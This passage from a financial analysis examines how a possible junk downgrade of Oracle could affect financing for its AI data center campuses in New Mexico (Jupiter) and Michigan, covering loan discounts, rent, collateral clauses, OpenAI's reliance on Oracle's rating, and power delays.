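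A bank asked to finance another campus can compare the return on a new loan with the return on Jupiter's. Someone who bought the Jupiter loan at 90 cents on the dollar would earn about 3 percentage points a year more than its interest rate if the borrower repaid in full after four years. A new loan would have to offer a similar return unless buyers thought the new site was less risky.

The discount may partly reflect such site problems. 钛媒体 attributes it to local opposition, while 高 emphasizes Oracle's borrowing and weaker credit. The Michigan notes have fallen by about as much since their sale, which suggests that investors are also worried about Oracle or AI in general. But those notes pay a fixed rate for 19 years, so higher Treasury yields explain some of their fall. Construction loans usually have floating rates, so Jupiter's discount is a clearer sign of credit risk, whether from the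 site or from Oracle.

A better measure of the loan's price may come from the Dutch bank ING, which reportedly put about $500 million of data center loans up for auction in November. They included a $25 million piece of the Jupiter loan, according to *A Wall Street Mystery Seller Is Now Trying to Dump $500 Million* (Ehsan, 2026). Bids were due on November 19. Nobody involved had said any of the loans were in trouble, and a bank may sell simply because it has lent too much to one industry.

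### From a downgrade to later revenue

A junk rating would make construction loans more expensive and reduce the number of willing lenders. In January, six months before S&P's downgrade, the investment bank TD Cowen found that US banks were already charging Oracle-linked projects spreads typical of junk, as high as 4.5 percentage points, Bisnow reports. A fall to junk would therefore raise borrowing costs less than it would for a company whose lenders still considered it safe. It could do more damage by excluding lenders whose rules require an investment-grade tenant.

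Lenders seem to care more about the tenant than about the developer. In June, the developer Cipher Digital offered junk bonds at a yield of 6.25% for a Texas data center that Amazon had leased for 15 years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds*). The Michigan notes had a higher rating but paid 7.5%. They may have had a longer maturity, which would explain part of the difference.

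**Rent**
The table applies different interest rates to the same $14 billion of campus debt, repaid in equal payments over 17 years. The 9% rate is close to what the Michigan notes yielded in October, and 11% is an assumed rate for a junk-rated tenant.

| Interest rate | Annual debt payments | Left for the owners if rent stays at $1.69 billion | Rent needed to keep the 14% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
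| 7.5% | $1.48 billion | $0.21 billion | $1.69 billion |
| 9% | $1.64 billion | $0.05 billion | $1.87 billion |
| 11% | $1.85 billion | -$0.16 billion | $2.11 billion |

At 9%, the owners would earn almost nothing on their $2 billion of equity, and at 11% the rent would not cover the debt payments. A developer that agreed on the rent before borrowing would have to renegotiate, put in more equity or give up the project. If the lease passes financing costs on to the tenant, Oracle pays the difference instead.

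Oracle could afford higher rents if developers could still borrow. Its future lease payments are worth roughly $165 billion today. The Michigan notes, the Jupiter loan and the $38 billion of loans that banks were struggling to sell in February account for $70 billion of that, and developers have probably financed some of the remaining $95 billion privately. Even if they had to borrow for all $95 billion at 11% instead of 9% and kept the 14% margin, Oracle's rent would rise by only about $1.7 billion a year, less than 2% of the $99 billion of EBITDA that Fitch's forecasts imply for fiscal 2029.

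A developer without a lender can keep building only until its own money runs out. Oracle warns that its data center space could be delayed if developers can't get financing. Financing trouble doesn't always stop work, though. Construction of the Michigan campus began before the April bond sale, in November 2025 according to KBRA or February 2026 according to The Star. A developer will more readily take the risk of starting without a lender if it expects to find one eventually.

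**Revenue.** Fitch forecasts that Oracle will have $180 billion of revenue in fiscal 2029. If Oracle has 10 gigawatts of capacity that year and its other businesses don't grow, each gigawatt would bring in about $13 billion a year. Opening a gigawatt six months late would then cost Oracle about $6.5 billion of revenue and, at a 55% margin, $3.6 billion of EBITDA. Three such delays in the same year would raise its leverage from 3 to about 3.5 times EBITDA, the ceiling Oracle has set itself for that year. These delays would cost Oracle far more than the extra rent and make it harder to regain an investment-grade rating. Oracle says late delivery of critical components could also expose it to penalties in some cases.

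### Clauses that a downgrade could trigger

In its annual report, Oracle says a downgrade could affect the terms or availability of data center leases, disqualify it from doing business with certain customers, and require it to provide more collateral or letters of credit under some contracts. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if its client doesn't. Oracle says its long-term power contracts could also require collateral.

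Oracle does not say in these warnings which contracts have such clauses, what rating would trigger them or how much collateral it would owe. KBRA's announcement mentions no collateral requirement linked to Oracle's rating in the Michigan leases, although a short summary could easily leave one out. The warning about leases may also refer mainly to leases Oracle has yet to sign, since a landlord that already has Oracle's guarantee can't change the terms after a downgrade unless the contract allows it.

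Oracle's future leases will cost it about $17 billion a year if it pays them evenly. If a fall to junk let landlords holding half of those leases each demand a letter of credit for one year's rent, Oracle would need $8.5 billion in letters of credit, which could use up most of its $10 billion bank credit line. Oracle might have to provide this collateral within weeks, whereas higher interest rates would raise its costs gradually over many years. Creditors would benefit if Oracle disclosed how much collateral it could owe at BB+.

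### Whether OpenAI is renting Oracle's rating

Dubitsky says OpenAI is "essentially renting Oracle's investment-grade rating". That is a fair description for the buildings, because the holders of the Michigan notes rely on Oracle's guarantee. OpenAI is still losing money and would probably have to pay much more to borrow $14 billion until 2045 on its own.

OpenAI has also promised less than Oracle has, since its five-year contract will end long before Oracle's leases do. Lenders financed the buildings because Oracle had signed the longer leases, but OpenAI could leave after five years. According to Dubitsky, S&P expects OpenAI to supply more than a third of Oracle's total revenue by fiscal 2028, so Oracle's credit rating, which OpenAI relies on, will depend increasingly on OpenAI.

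But Oracle is paid for taking this risk, and lenders know who will use the buildings. They charged more to finance the Michigan campus than buyers of Cipher's bonds charged for an Amazon site, and they made Oracle tighten its lease. OpenAI is therefore relying on a rating that lenders already discount. That reliance is also weaker for chips than for buildings, because Oracle borrows less when a customer prepays or supplies its own hardware.

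If Oracle's rating fell to junk, OpenAI would lose much of this benefit on new campuses. It could sign more contracts with companies that have stronger credit, such as Microsoft or Amazon, but they might ask for higher prices or commit less capacity to one customer.

### What would keep construction going

Lenders normally can't withdraw a loan because its market price has fallen. The banks and investors that hold the debt take the loss, and the developer keeps the money. This protection is strongest for Michigan, where investors have already bought the notes. Jupiter's protection depends partly on whether its loan conditions mention Oracle's rating, because banks usually pay out a construction loan in stages and can refuse a payment if the borrower breaks those conditions. Blue Owl said in September that its financial commitments to Jupiter had not changed.

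Customers can also pay for more of the equipment. Ehsan quotes Oracle's management as saying that capital "does not all have to flow from Oracle's side". In Michigan, a customer that supplied all the chips might cover most of the $27 billion that the developers' financing doesn't. That would make it much easier to open a finished building, but it wouldn't help a developer borrow to build one.

Another company might want the space, too. Under the Michigan leases, Oracle can sublet its buildings and needs the landlord's consent only if the subtenant is connected to the landlord. Oracle would normally still owe the full rent if the subtenant stopped paying. To transfer a lease to an unrelated company, Oracle needs the landlord's written consent. A landlord would have good reason to agree if the new tenant were Amazon.

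A site with permits and power but no financing could attract a tenant with stronger credit. A developer that replaced Oracle with Amazon would probably find cheaper loans. A fall to junk could therefore reduce Oracle's own program by much more than it reduced total US data center construction. But demand from other tenants could come from fewer customers than it appears. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Samsung executives in October that the industry had double-counted demand and that only OpenAI and Anthropic were driving major growth, according to Dubitsky.

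### Delays that financing can't explain

In September 2026, Oracle sent Jupiter's developer a force majeure notice, which a company uses to seek relief from a contract because of events outside its control. Oracle cited possible delays in getting power for the site, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). Oracle said the project was still on schedule. It also said the notice didn't mean it was leaving the project, according to Free Press Journal's *Oracle Invokes Force Majeure On Massive New Mexico AI Data Center Project*.

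Jupiter already had its $18 billion loan, so its problem was not a lack of financing, and an investment-grade rating would not have secured the power connection. Banks were quoting the loan at about 90 cents on the dollar six days before the notice became public, so the news did not cause the discount, although some traders may already have known about the problem.

| Campus | Problem | Likely cause |
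|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2025 | Blackstone paused financing talks until the township allowed the project | Local opposition |
| Michigan, winter of 2025–26 | Blue Owl backed out and lenders demanded a stricter lease | Financing, partly because of concern about Oracle |
| Jupiter, by September 2026 | Banks could not sell the loan near face value | Disputed: local opposition or Oracle's credit |
| Jupiter, September 2026 | Possible delay beyond the planned 2028 opening | Power |

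The notice probably saves Oracle little. A person familiar with the contract told Reuters that Oracle was responsible for securing the power, could not end the lease under any circumstances and had to cover the debt costs. Blue Owl earns 9% a year on its equity during development and expects about 11% once the campus is complete. The notice extends the period at the lower rate, a difference of about $60 million a year on $3 billion. Interest on the $18 billion loan would be about $1.3 billion a year at an assumed rate of 7%.

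So a power delay could still harm Oracle's credit. If Jupiter opened a year late, Oracle could owe more than $1 billion in financing costs with no revenue from the campus to cover them. The delay could contribute to a downgrade, which would make the next campus harder to finance even if its power was ready.
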